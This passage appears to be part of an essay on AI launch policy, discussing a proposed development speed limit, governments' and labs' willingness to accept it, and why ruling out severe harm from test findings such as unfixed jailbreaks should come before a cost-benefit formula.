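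A published limit could also make orders more predictable. A lab well below it could argue that its model needs no emergency restriction, and a lab close to it would know to approach the government early. Commerce could still send letters, so a lab below the limit would have no guarantee of avoiding an order.

The effect on internal use depends on what the limit covers. Pachocki's limit would apply to development, so a lab could not avoid it by keeping a model for its own staff. Spare computers would also be less valuable, because the lab could not use them to train a model beyond the limit. If the limit covered only release, labs would continue training, keep their strongest models internal and use them for research, which would widen the gap between what they have and what the public can see.

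A limit is most useful if every serious competitor accepts it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic, now a listed company, and the developers of open-weight models would agree. Governments may not support a limit either. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that China does not overtake it during a slowdown, which may make Beijing even less likely to take part.

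### Why severe harm comes before the sum

The formula includes only the lab's own gains and losses. If criminals used its model to shut down hospitals or make a virus, most of the victims would have had no say in the launch and no share of the revenue. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, but the damage could be much greater.

The lab could add a term for expected harm, but the answer would then depend almost entirely on a guess about how likely that harm is. Suppose that severe harm would cost $300 billion and that a public launch adds a 0.1% chance of it. The expected harm is $300 million, nearly the same as the cost of the 13-day preview in the revenue example. At 0.01% it is $30 million, which would hardly affect the decision, and at 1% it is $3 billion, which would outweigh everything else. By the rule of thumb used earlier for jailbreaks, ruling out even a 0.1% chance would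 take about 3,000 trials without a failure, all resembling what real attackers will do, and no lab can run such trials for a catastrophe.

A lab should therefore use its test results to rule out options that could lead to severe harm, as in the earlier table of findings, and then apply the formula only to the rest. For example, an unfixed universal jailbreak rules out a public launch however large *V* is.

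The strongest objection is that withholding a model also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and defenders who lack a strong model may leave security flaws open to attackers. This is a serious concern, but it supports narrower restrictions more than it supports accepting the risk. A lab can often provide much of the benefit by giving vetted researchers access or releasing finished security patches while it repairs the safeguards. It can also still launch the model later, whereas nobody could recall a virus that the model had helped someone make and release.

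The lab still decides which findings rule an option out, and it will be most tempted to relax its limits when it expects the most revenue from the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Such a promise is easier to keep if the lab lists the disqualifying findings before it knows the test results or the sales forecast, and gives the list to outside evaluators who can tell if the lab changes it.
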